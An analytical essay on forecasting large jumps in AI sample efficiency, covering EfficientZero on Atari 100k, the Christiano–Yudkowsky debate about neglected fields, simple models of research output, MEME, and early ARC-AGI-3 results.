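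The gains from two other changes grew with the amount of computation. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, the type behind current language models. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage rose from about 8x at a modest level of accuracy to 29x at a higher one. The other was a better division of computation between larger models and more training text. When the results are extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress happens more in jumps than a smooth exponential trend suggests.

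Their results also explain how a single discovery can look like steady progress. If a new method helps more at larger scales and budgets keep growing, measured efficiency will rise year after year without another discovery. On Atari 100k the number of samples is fixed, so a new method's full benefit should appear at once, although computation per sample can still grow.

Whether the switch to Transformers counts as a large jump also depends on the baseline. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the gain at about 60x. At one halving every eight months, that equals about four years of progress, but the eight-month figure already includes the Transformer. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, everything else together gave only about a tenfold gain in 11 years. At that rate, a 60x gain equals about 20 years of progress, which would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

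The older method chosen for comparison can change the result even more. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models with the same design. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against standard Transformers.

All these estimates are very uncertain. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collects estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, with error bars running from 1.1x to 300x. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. A gain measured over a short interval should not be turned into a yearly rate, because the result can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Annualized, that is a gain of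 5¹², or more than 200 million.

The same author questions whether Gundlach and colleagues' results hold at large scales. Their experiments on LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so they had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which the author considers a major source of progress. The conclusion that most individual changes are small is better supported than the estimate of how much the two largest contributed.

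### The best reference class for reinforcement learning

The closest comparison to reinforcement learning sample efficiency is other machine learning research that measures how much data or computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers in both fields combine changes to networks and training objectives, test them on shared benchmarks, and see efficiency double in about a year or less. Bridges and pyramids are weaker comparisons because they change over decades. Textbook algorithms are also weaker comparisons because they can improve a million-fold in one step when the mathematics allows it, while an agent still has to collect enough experience to learn the game.

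Language models aren't a perfect match for Atari 100k either, because far more people and money go into them and much of their measured progress depends on growing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues still provide a rough count of large gains. Of the eight kinds of change in their reconstruction, only the switch to Transformers gained more than 10x at 2023 budgets, and only one other gained more than 3x. The count covers only innovations famous enough for someone to test.

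Large jumps have been similarly frequent on Atari 100k. After SimPLe, five agents raised the benchmark's record median score. Four raised it by 10% to 55%, and EfficientZero nearly tripled it. One in five is probably too high as a base rate, because Atari 100k is well known largely for EfficientZero's result. A forecaster who starts from this benchmark is choosing a trend because of its jump, as AI Impacts did.

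A reasonable starting estimate is that about one in ten record-setting papers will make a jump as large as EfficientZero's, though anything from one in 20 to one in five is defensible. This is a judgment based on a few small, imperfect samples. The rate is per record, so the yearly chance of a jump is lower on benchmarks where records have become rare.

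## Whether neglect explains large jumps

A base rate of one jump in ten records treats all records alike, whether they come from busy fields or ones where hardly anyone has tried. Paul Christiano argued in November 2021 that large jumps are more likely where few people have tried, after Eliezer Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero as evidence against Christiano's view that AI progress is smooth. If Christiano is right, a forecaster should raise the chance of a jump on a neglected benchmark and lower it on a busy one. However, people can call almost any field neglected after a jump has happened.

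### Yudkowsky's challenge

In the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's case rested on four premises:

1. EfficientZero learned Atari games from several times less play than the best earlier agent needed.
2. It did so in the line of research closest to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.
3. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built MuZero, had put substantial effort into that line.
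4. If progress is smooth wherever capable people work hard, a gain of that size shouldn't happen there.

He concluded that Christiano's view didn't describe present-day AI. Christiano would have to "defy or excuse" the result, either by denying that it was a big jump over the real previous best or by explaining why his view allowed one, perhaps because nobody had worked hard on the benchmark for two years.

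Yudkowsky soon gave up the first premise in the form he needed. He had thought the gain might be 10x to 100x. Holden Karnofsky, another participant, asked whether the 4x estimate then available could support so strong a conclusion, and Yudkowsky agreed that 4x over two years was the normal speed of software improvement. He wasn't yet confident that 4x was correct, though, and said a 10x gain could lead to the kind of abrupt future he has in mind. The gain over SPR is plausibly 3x to 8x or more, so the premise is weak but not refuted.

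Christiano rejected the second premise. EfficientZero's main advance was in how fast an agent learns to predict Atari games, which has very little economic value. He thought this would be central to AGI only if Yudkowsky's theory of how AGI will arise were right. He also thought the fourth premise misstated his view.

### How Christiano's probabilities depend on effort

Christiano claimed that when many people are making slow, steady progress in a field, giant jumps are typically surprising and account for less than half of total progress. He also claimed that when a field is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working in it.

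Neither claim rules out a jump. He expects the probability of one to change continuously with facts about the case:

- how fast earlier progress was;
- how many people worked on the earlier projects, and how directly they aimed at the metric in question;
- how many people work on the new project, and how directly they aim at it.

A 4x gain in sample efficiency in a year is less surprising if previous years brought similar gains. It is also less surprising if it came from a large team focused on sample efficiency, after earlier work by teams that were small or had other goals.

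Christiano would have given a new project the size of Ye and colleagues' a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress if DeepMind had put at least as much effort into sample efficiency on the easier Atari games in 2020 and made no significant progress. Big progress would have surprised him more if DeepMind had tried much harder than that and still failed. He thought that, without such a failed attempt, more than 10% of the field's progress would probably come from jumps like EfficientZero's.

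These numbers don't show how much neglect matters. The first is the chance that one project succeeds, and the second is a share of all progress in the field, so a forecaster can't divide one by the other. The second is also only a lower bound. Christiano clearly thinks a failed attempt by DeepMind makes a later jump less likely, but it's unclear whether he would cut the probability by a tenth or by three quarters.

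### What DeepMind had tried

Much of the argument was therefore about whether DeepMind had tried to do what EfficientZero did. Beth Barnes, another participant, was puzzled that DeepMind hadn't already used the consistency loss, because it seemed obvious to her and people had been discussing it since about 2018. Rohin Shah speculated that the technique might hurt performance in board games, and that DeepMind wanted one algorithm for everything.

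Richard Ngo expected that Yudkowsky would argue that DeepMind regarded both sample efficiency and Atari as steps toward AGI, so if it had neglected them, people aiming at AGI don't reliably work on what leads there. Christiano replied that Atari poses many different problems, about ten of which he found more interesting than learning one game in two hours. He also pointed out that in four years DeepMind had published blog posts about only two Atari agents, MuZero and Agent57. Shah was confident that at least some people at DeepMind cared about the problem. Christiano agreed but said this didn't show that their effort was large compared with that of academics.

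Barnes asked a friend at DeepMind, who said that DeepMind had tried the technique before it was focused on data efficiency, found that it didn't help at the time, and then ignored it for a while. That fits Christiano's account. Christiano had said which answer would surprise him, and given his 10 to 20% figure, about six hours before Barnes passed on the friend's reply. The evidence is still a secondhand report from one unnamed employee.

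Before Barnes reported back, Christiano had noticed that DeepMind researchers had tested a similar method of their own on harder environments than Atari. By his account, adding SPR's kind of prediction to MuZero gave them about a 2x improvement over MuZero alone. On 26 November he listed three developments in his favor: the gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had similar results, and DeepMind hadn't cared much about the metric. He wrote that if only one of these had been true, he would have moved toward Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and awarded him a "Bayes point", meaning that the outcome had been likelier on Christiano's view than on his own.

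However, the DeepMind paper complicates the claim that the idea was neglected. The paper makes it less plausible that a small team had overtaken a large laboratory, but it also means that one more capable group was working on the idea than outsiders could see. A forecaster who counted published papers in October 2021 would have missed that group.

### Can neglect excuse any jump?

Before EfficientZero appeared, six Atari 100k agents, from SimPLe to SPR, had come out within 16 months of each other. Christiano described the benchmark as one that people had worked on for a few years with fairly rapid improvement. But few teams had a good implementation of MuZero's search and were also trying to save samples. Christiano said he would have been more surprised if several academic groups had met that description and failed to set a record. It is reasonable to distinguish such teams from others working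 on the benchmark, but he did so after seeing which combination had worked.

Reclassifying a few jumps can make neglect appear to matter when it doesn't. Suppose 100 papers set records, half of them in busy fields and half in neglected ones, and that neglect has no effect, so each half contains five jumps. Observers then re-examine the five jumps in busy fields, but not the ordinary records, and decide that in two cases few people had been aiming at that exact metric. Moving those two cases to the neglected group leaves the busy fields with three jumps in 48 records, or 6%, and gives the neglected fields seven in 52, or 13%, so jumps appear twice as common under neglect.

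Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name a future event that would test Christiano's view, he felt he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. He asked how surprising it would be if a single company released really good machine translation in 2022. Christiano answered that he would need to know how many people Google had working on translation and how much money it made. He said a team of ten might well beat Google Translate by a wide margin, and he couldn't yet say how surprised he would be.

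Before the event, anyone could have looked up the facts he asked for, so that answer is less evasive than it sounds. Christiano also offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named, and Yudkowsky conceded that he had trouble naming test cases for his own view that the future is mostly unpredictable. A forecaster who expects almost anything can't claim much credit when something odd happens. Christiano said that citing an event he had given a 10% chance achieves little unless the other person gave it a higher chance and can say which ordinary outcomes they thought less likely than he did.

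Yudkowsky accepted that the two forecasters have to be compared over many events. Even if progress is jumpy, most weeks bring nothing remarkable, so he expected Christiano's forecasts to do slightly better in most weeks and his own to more than make up the difference every year or two. Suppose one forecaster gives each new record a 5% chance of being a jump and the other gives it 15%. A jump favors the second by 3 to 1, while an ordinary record favors the first by 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.12 to 1, so about ten ordinary records offset one jump. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 for either forecaster would take about 30 to 45 records on average. Only five agents have raised the median on Atari 100k since SimPLe, so one benchmark can't settle the disagreement, let alone a single result like EfficientZero.

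### Whether transformative AI could come from a neglected field

Yudkowsky replied that even if neglect explains EfficientZero, the work leading to AGI might be neglected too. People often fail to invest in promising research, and he saw no reason for that to change just before the most important advance. If that work is neglected, smooth progress in busy fields is not reassuring, because the decisive step will come from outside them.

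Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He ranked several fields from least to most crowded:

EfficientZero → language modeling in 2016 → computer vision in 2014 → language modeling in 2021 → computer vision in 2021

He expects work on anything close to transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, to be far more crowded than the most crowded areas of AI research. He estimated that even language modeling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. He thought the work behind EfficientZero was at least 1,000 times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

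His reason is that investors fund methods before they become the best. He argued that a great many investors would have been excited if MuZero had come within a factor of four of the best sample efficiency on tasks people care about. People will spend more money on a possible breakthrough when the stakes are higher.

Yudkowsky answered with an analogy from evolution. For most of their history, humans were slower than cheetahs, so an investor who wanted speed would have backed cheetahs. Humans used their intelligence to build faster vehicles only after they already dominated the planet. Similarly, investors might pay for better factory robots while the research that leads to AGI remains unprofitable until shortly before AGI arrives.

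Christiano thought this compared the wrong products. An early, mediocre AGI might make a poor factory robot but would still be extremely valuable for automating research, above all research on AI. He expected that to start years before AI could take over the world, which would leave time for investment to arrive. They disagree here about how useful the early versions will be, and Atari records provide almost no evidence about that.

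He said that big applications of AI that come from clever insights in uncrowded fields would count against his view, provided "big" and "uncrowded" were both quantified. He would be very surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making reinforcement learning work for robots, because much larger teams at laboratories with over $100 million in funding were working on that. EfficientZero V2 has since extended the method to simulated bodies, but a good score in a simulator isn't the kind of application he meant.

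### Where a field ends

A reader commenting on the published transcript objected that Christiano's predictions depend on how broadly one defines a field. When the Wright brothers built their airplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Similarly, if a small group builds transformative AI with some new technology X, a defender of Christiano's view could say the jump was unsurprising because few people were working on X, even though many were working on AI.

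EfficientZero shows the same ambiguity:

| Edge of the field | Earlier work inside it | Rise in the best median score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that search, on Atari 100k | MuZero, built for much larger budgets | 5.1x |
| All agents on Atari 100k | Six agents in 16 months | 2.8x |
| Atari agents with any amount of play | DQN and its descendants, MuZero, Agent57 | none |

The jump was huge in the first row, where there was little earlier work. Much more earlier work had been done in the last row, and EfficientZero set no record there because agents trained on more play had already scored far higher.

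This illustrates another commenter's reply that narrower fields should be jumpier. A broad field averages over many narrow ones, so a leap in one barely changes the average. Redrawing a field's boundary therefore changes both the amount of effort and the expected size of jumps, and a forecaster who fixes the metric first has much less room to cheat. The objector accepted this but asked how to weight the parts. The Manhattan Project might be a small step for military technology averaged over all its branches, but it had an enormous effect on the world. If a few branches matter far more than the rest, averaging hides the jumps that people most want to predict.

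A different commenter said that startups looked like an exception only because people remember the winners. If startups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, something would be wrong with the smooth view, but a return of 10% after counting the failures would be unremarkable. The objector replied, correctly, that a smooth expected path doesn't imply a smooth actual one. This matters here because forecasting the next record requires the whole spread of outcomes.

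Christiano replied that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones and take work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new method overtakes the old one, but in a big field people notice and invest well before that. Forecasters can then track both methods' progress and estimate when the curves will cross. He gave solar power, digital computers and early automobiles as examples. He accepted that some private projects put in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything, which makes steady progress look like a jump to outsiders, but he thought these projects were becoming rarer.

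Critics cited the automobile against Christiano. Cars attracted little money while they were worse than horses, which left more room for rapid improvement once people switched. An investor in horses would also have found the early models easy to ignore. Both descriptions fit the history. Christiano's advice works only if a forecaster is already watching the weaker method and measuring how fast it improves. In principle, a forecaster could have done this before EfficientZero, because MuZero was famous and running it at small budgets would have shown how weak it was there.

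In the same comments, Christiano estimated that about 10% of progress on algorithmic problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. On Atari 100k the share was far higher, since EfficientZero alone accounted for about half of the rise in the median up to 2021. But he counted larger steps as smooth when fewer people were working on a problem. By that definition, a 4x step in a small field may not be a jump, so the 10% figure can't be checked until someone specifies how large a step counts as smooth in each field.

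### Whether crowded fields are smooth or smooth fields are crowded

Even a reliable link between crowding and smooth progress wouldn't show that crowding makes progress smooth. The same objector suggested that the causation runs the other way. Many people join a field when it offers many small, profitable improvements, because many can contribute, and most stay away when it offers only a few large and difficult ones. Crowding would then be a sign that small improvements are available now, but only weak evidence that no large one remains to be found.

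Academic careers could strengthen this effect. *leogao's shortform* argues that researchers who need many publications settle in niches where they have a recipe for easy, low-risk papers, which makes a really big breakthrough less likely. Yudkowsky similarly guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, but that most were applying existing techniques to another language or adding a tweak that beat the record by 1.2%. If that is typical, the number of people working in a field overstates how thoroughly it has been searched, and a crowded field might still have a large improvement that nobody has looked for.

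Rob Bensinger raised a more basic doubt in a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that hiring more researchers doesn't change whether there is a reachable algorithm that reasons about science as well as a person without enormous computing power, because that is a fact about the physical world. More researchers may find the algorithm sooner, but if it can't be broken into parts, the improvement will be just as large.

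More research effort can make progress smoother only when an advance is made up of separate parts. Suppose four independent ideas each improve sample efficiency by 1.4x. A team that works alone for two years and publishes all four together will report a gain of about 4x, while four competing teams will publish four gains of 1.4x each. But if the 4x gain comes from one indivisible idea, the record will jump by 4x however many teams are working on it.

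Ye and colleagues' tests, in which they removed one addition at a time, suggest that EfficientZero was a mixture of the two. Two of the reduced versions still beat SPR's median, so another team could have set a record with either one first. Each would have split the rise from SPR to the full agent differently:

| Published first | First step | Second step, to 1.160 |
|---|---|---|
| Version without correction of old data | 2.0x | 1.4x |
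| Version without value prefix | 1.3x | 2.1x |

If more researchers had worked in the field, the 2.8x rise would probably have come in two steps, and one of them would still have been about 2x, whichever order the components were added in. These ratios come from noisy scores, and a third step might have been possible, because Ye and colleagues didn't test the consistency loss on its own. Still, the jump seems to be due partly to neglect and partly to the way the components depended on one another, which more researchers would not have changed.

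The two directions of causation imply different outcomes when a funder or a competition brings many new people to a benchmark for reasons unrelated to how easy it is. If crowding makes progress smooth, later jumps should be smaller than earlier ones. If people gather where small improvements are plentiful, the jumps should be just as large but come sooner. Comparing existing busy and quiet fields can't separate these explanations.

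### What a forecaster has to record first

Some of this evidence can still be gathered years later. Published papers have dates, so anyone can count the groups that worked on Atari 100k before November 2021, as long as the rule for what counts doesn't depend on which paper did best. Researchers can also produce learning curves and run tests that remove one component.

Failed and unpublished work is much harder to recover. DeepMind's early attempt with the consistency loss is known only because Barnes knew someone to ask. The aims of earlier teams are just as hard to establish, since almost any Atari paper can be read as an attempt to save samples or to do something else. Christiano guessed that an academic in the field would have expected big gains from combining SPR with MuZero's search, but he admitted that a guess made after the result might not be trusted.

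To test whether neglect predicts jumps, a forecaster has to write down, before the next record is known, the metric and the boundaries of the field, the groups working on it and roughly how much they are spending, the size of gain that will count as a jump, and the probability of one. The forecaster has to do the same for benchmarks that turn out not to jump. Without these records, a list of neglected fields that produced jumps would look the same whether Christiano is right or wrong.

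## Measuring research attention and testing its effect

A forecaster needs a count of research attention to record how crowded a field is before the next result appears. Each available count has a serious fault, but several together can still distinguish metrics that get a lot of attention from those that get little.

### Counting who is trying

The easiest count is the number of papers each year that report a result on the metric. Citations are a poor substitute. Dorner mentions a 2018 set of robot-learning tasks that had 31 citations, but only one of the citing papers reported a result on the tasks. Even a count of papers could show attention rising when it was constant, if the search favors recent papers. Dorner searched for the most-cited papers overall and from the last one and two years, and he warns that this probably found recent papers that set no record more often than old ones.

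The number of new entrants, groups reporting their first result on the metric, shows whether attention is growing. But groups tend to enter after a success. For example, many groups worked on Atari sample efficiency after EfficientZero, but counting them doesn't show how many were working on it before.

Counting authors gives more weight to large teams, but the forecaster has to decide whose work is relevant. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) counted everyone who had published a paper labelled as reinforcement learning in OpenAlex, a database of research papers. Most of these people may never have worked on sample efficiency. A count of Atari 100k authors would be more relevant to sample efficiency, but it would start near zero in 2019, so it would grow much faster. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice greatly affects measured growth in a new field.

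The amount of computation used shows how much a group was willing to spend, but papers often omit the experiments before the final run. More computation can also raise scores directly, so a forecaster can't easily tell whether more attention or more hardware produced a gain.

Prizes are easy to record because they have a date and an amount, but the contests for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, show how loosely they track attention. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the 2020 contest offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, while the 2024 contest offered over $1 million and drew 1,430, an increase of only 57%. In 2025 the number of teams barely changed, at 1,455, but paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. A prize can also attract people who work under different conditions from those who set the records. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates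 contest entries for the newest ARC benchmark, which run offline on one GPU for nine hours, from tests of commercial models with no such limit.

It also matters whether the strongest laboratories have tried to improve sample efficiency, and their papers often state their aims. *Agent57* (2020) presented the first agent to beat the human score on all 57 Atari games and left better data efficiency to future research. A reader in 2020 could have noted that DeepMind had not yet focused on making this agent sample-efficient. But published aims don't reveal private attempts, such as DeepMind's early test of the consistency loss.

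Unpublished failures are the worst gap, and they affect almost every count. Suppose one team tries to beat record A and succeeds, while 20 teams try to beat record B and only one succeeds. If only the winners publish, A and B each have one paper and one new record, although the success rate was 100% for A and 5% for B. The number of papers will then rise and fall with progress even if extra attempts achieve nothing.

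Open contests reduce this problem because they list the losing teams. An even better record exists for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform that counts every test, whether or not the change helps. Atari 100k has no similar record of attempts.

### Progress as a sum of finds

A simple model shows why more attention might make progress smoother. Suppose each year's progress is the sum of many finds, such as a better setting or a new training objective, and each find is worth some fraction of a doubling in sample efficiency. Let n be the average number of finds per year, and let their sizes have mean m and standard deviation s, both in doublings. If finds arrive independently of each other, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution, and:

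mean progress = n × m

variance of progress = n × (m² + s²)

If there are five finds a year on average, and each adds a mean of 0.2 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.3, progress averages one doubling a year. The variance is 5 × (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.65, giving a standard deviation of 0.81. A 4x year is two doublings, which is 1.24 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal approximation, the chance of at least that much progress is 11%. It would be 7% if there were exactly five finds every year, and the difference comes from uncertainty about how many finds there will be.

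Now suppose the field is crowded, with fifty finds a year, each a tenth as large. Progress still averages one doubling a year, but its standard deviation falls to 0.25. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a 4x gain in one year is then about 0.004%.

Attention might instead produce more finds of the original size. Fifty of those would give ten doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The ups and downs are larger in doublings but smaller compared with the trend. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean expresses them in years of progress:

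standard deviation in years = √((1 + (s/m)²) / n)

This is 0.81 years with five finds and 0.25 years with fifty, whatever their average size. In this model, more finds make progress smoother relative to its trend, whether or not they also make it faster.

### When a few finds are much larger than the rest

The mean and standard deviation don't determine the chance of an extreme year. Suppose nine finds in ten are worth 0.1 doublings and the tenth is worth 1.1. The mean is still 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.3, but a large find arrives every two years on average, and large finds account for just over half of all progress. The table gives the chance of a year with at least the stated gain. Progress averages one doubling a year in every column.

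| Gain in a year | Five finds, normal approximation | Five finds, one in ten large | Only the small finds split into tenths | All finds split into tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 11% | 10% | 9% | 0.05% |
| 8x | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.4% | almost 0 |
| 16x | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

The normal approximation works well for a 4x year but understates the chance of a 16x year by a factor of about 40. The last two columns matter more for the argument about neglect. If a crowd of researchers can break every advance into small pieces, 4x years almost disappear. If they can split only the small advances, the chance of a 4x year falls from 10% to 9%, even though the number of finds rises from five a year to more than 45.

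Attention can have the opposite effect if the sizes of finds are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large finds are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. An extreme year then usually comes from one enormous find, so in a year with n finds, the chance of such an extreme is roughly n times the chance that a single find is that large. If more researchers produce more finds of the same kind, a jump of any given size becomes more likely.

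The chess engine Stockfish offers some evidence about which case is realistic. Erdil and colleagues estimated how the computation it needed to play at a given strength fell over time. Its efficiency rose mostly in small steps from 2013 to 2024, but it jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Stockfish was a busy project with years of recorded tests. In simulations, even a model that allowed heavy tails rarely produced a jump like the one in 2020.

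They fitted the model to the earlier part of the series and tested it on the rest, making sure that the earlier part included 2020 so that the model could learn from the jump. Without that year, the estimated distribution was close to a bell curve, so a forecaster who relied on Stockfish's record up to 2019 would have considered such a jump almost impossible.

Finds may not be independent either. Dorner describes a lull in Atari sample efficiency in 2016, followed by rapid progress in 2017 after C51 appeared. He suggests that a breakthrough opens up a new set of easy improvements, which would make finds cluster. If clustering doubled the variance in the number of finds, the chance of a 4x year in the five-find example would rise from 11% to 14%.

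### Retuning Rainbow

In the model, the average find stays the same size, but the first serious effort on a neglected metric can bring much larger gains.

In 2019 and 2020, for example, two groups retuned Rainbow to be more than ten times as sample-efficient at small budgets, a gain of over 3.3 doublings. They did this mainly by raising the replay ratio, and one of their versions used 32 times as much computation per sample. Dorner attributes the gain to renewed attention to small budgets rather than to a new concept.

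However, the tenfold figure compares retuned Rainbow with its earlier settings, and SimPLe already held the small-budget record by then. The two retuned versions, DER and OTRainbow, beat SimPLe's median score by only 31% and 42%. Researchers who study a neglected metric can easily report a huge gain over a method that nobody had tuned for it.

A forecaster can look for this kind of gain in advance by checking whether anyone has tuned the best existing method for the metric. If nobody has, tuning it usually takes much less work than inventing a new agent.

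### From Agent57 to MEME

The next example required more than tuning. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score on all 57 games. Two and a half years later, DeepMind researchers set out to reach the same goal with fewer frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that their agent, MEME, needed 390 million, or 200 times fewer.

MEME is a version of Agent57 modified to remove whatever slowed its learning. Agent57 learns 32 policies, which differ in how much weight they give to exploration and to distant rewards, and a controller chooses which one plays. MEME trains all 32 policies on each stretch of experience, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. MEME also calculates its learning targets with the latest version of its network instead of an older copy, so a rare reward affects other estimates sooner.

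These changes would have made training unstable, so the researchers made MEME skip any update that would move an estimate further from the older copy's when the two already differ too much. They also rescaled the errors so that policies with large rewards wouldn't dominate the others. Finally, they used a deeper network and made the policy change more smoothly.

The 200x figure reflects the slowest game, because an agent meets the goal only when it has passed the human score in all 57 games. In the median game, MEME needed 35 times fewer frames than Agent57. The gain ranged from 9x in Road Runner to 721x in Skiing.

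At Dorner's Atari doubling times of 10 to 18 months, a 200x improvement corresponds to 76 to 138 months of progress. MEME appeared 30 months after Agent57, so it was about four to nine years ahead of that trend. But Dorner measured median scores, and progress on the hardest games may follow a different trend. Agent57 is also the wrong baseline for many individual games, because EfficientZero had already passed the human score in 14 of them with 400,000 frames.

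MEME still shows that a capable laboratory can miss a very large gain for years if it is working toward a different goal. The gain may look like one jump because DeepMind published all the changes together. If the four main components had contributed equally to the 35x gain in the median game, each would have added about 1.3 doublings, far more than the 0.2 in the example above.

Rainbow and MEME don't show how likely new attention is to produce a large gain, because both are well known as a result of their success. A fair test would also include neglected metrics that researchers targeted without much success, but those attempts are the least likely to be published.

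### Six months of heavy attention on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 attracted attention from its launch in March 2026. It offered $2 million in prizes, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested models from four leading companies at launch.

The benchmark consists of 135 unfamiliar games. In each one the player sees a grid of colored cells and receives no instructions, not even the goal. It has to work out the rules by acting. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. For each completed level, the official scorer applies the following formula, as *VISTA* (2026) states it:

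level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the upper-median number of actions among first-time human players who finished the level. An unfinished level scores 0. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

If a model finishes the first three of five levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline, each of those levels scores 0.25. Together they carry 6/15 of the weight, so the game's score is 10%. If the model had matched the human baseline on those three levels, the score would be 40%.

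These were the record scores in ARC Prize's standard test, which gives every company's model the same simple interface:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The second score comes from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last score is 125 times the first, but that ratio doesn't measure a gain in sample efficiency. At launch, ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finished scored at least (1/5)², or 4%. An overall score of 0.5% therefore means the model failed to finish most levels, and for those levels there is no earlier number of actions to compare with GPT-6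 Astra's. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games first and become efficient later, but found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally needed about as many actions as people do.

These results don't extend the Atari trend either. An Atari 100k agent has to learn everything from its own play, even what a wall or a moving object is. By contrast, the models tested on ARC-AGI-3 have already learned from enormous amounts of text and other data. They build on that during a game by reasoning about what they have seen and keeping notes, which is how they can solve a level in a few dozen actions, while Atari agents get 100,000 steps. The score doesn't account for earlier training, so a developer can raise it by adding relevant training beforehand. In Atari 100k, that would break the rule that agents start from scratch.

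The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize nevertheless attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning.

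Progress was clearly fast, but it is harder to judge how smooth it was. The record rose almost fourfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5, and both scores date from July. However, The Decoder also reports a score of about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models, which would make the last increase only about 1.5x.

The test interface also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, because the standard test discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI used settings that kept its reasoning and summarized older material. That is higher than Opus 5's score in the standard test. GPT-6 Astra likewise rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. Changing the settings thus had as much effect as a new generation of models, so a forecaster who mixed results from the two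 kinds of test would see jumps that no new model had caused.

Even without those problems, ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show whether crowding makes progress smooth. Reasoning models were a crowded field in March 2026, but the test was new. Progress in its first six months may resemble the retuning of Rainbow more than later progress on a mature benchmark.

### More researchers for the same rate of progress

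The gains from new attention need not continue at the same pace. Economists describe this with a formula that Erdil and colleagues apply to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency already achieved, I is the amount of research and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If both A and I grow exponentially, A grows r = λ/β times as fast as I. This ratio is called the returns to research effort.

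Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated r at about 0.32 for the whole US economy. Productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by more than 5%. By that estimate of r, keeping the growth rate constant requires about nine times as much research each time productivity doubles.

Progress in reinforcement learning appears to be much easier. Using Dorner's doubling time of 11 months, Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 1.58 for sample efficiency, with a 90% interval from 0.46 to 3.67. To keep the rate of progress steady, the number of researchers has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time sample efficiency doubles. That means 55% more researchers at the central estimate, 4.5 times as many at the low end of the interval, and 21% more at the high end.

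If the number of researchers stays constant, progress slows. The central estimate of β is about 1, which means each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. If the last doubling took 11 months, the next would take about 22 and the one after that about 44. The slowdown on Atari 100k since 2021 fits this pattern, but nobody has counted the researchers who were trying to improve sample efficiency on that benchmark.

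These estimates are fragile. The one for reinforcement learning rests on a single doubling time and the growth in the number of authors over the same years. The 90% interval for λ runs from 0.27 to 6.65, so doubling the number of researchers could multiply the rate of progress by anything from 1.2 to 100. Even Bloom's much longer series provides only weak evidence that research drives productivity. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that research had no effect (p = 0.13).

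Stockfish gives a better estimate, with 255 measurements of its efficiency. Doubling the number of daily tests is associated with about 31% faster progress, a statistically significant link (p = 0.004). The estimated r is 0.83, whereas simply dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in tests would have given 2.4. But Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that developers run more tests when the program looks easy to improve, the same problem of cause and effect as in the debate about crowded fields.

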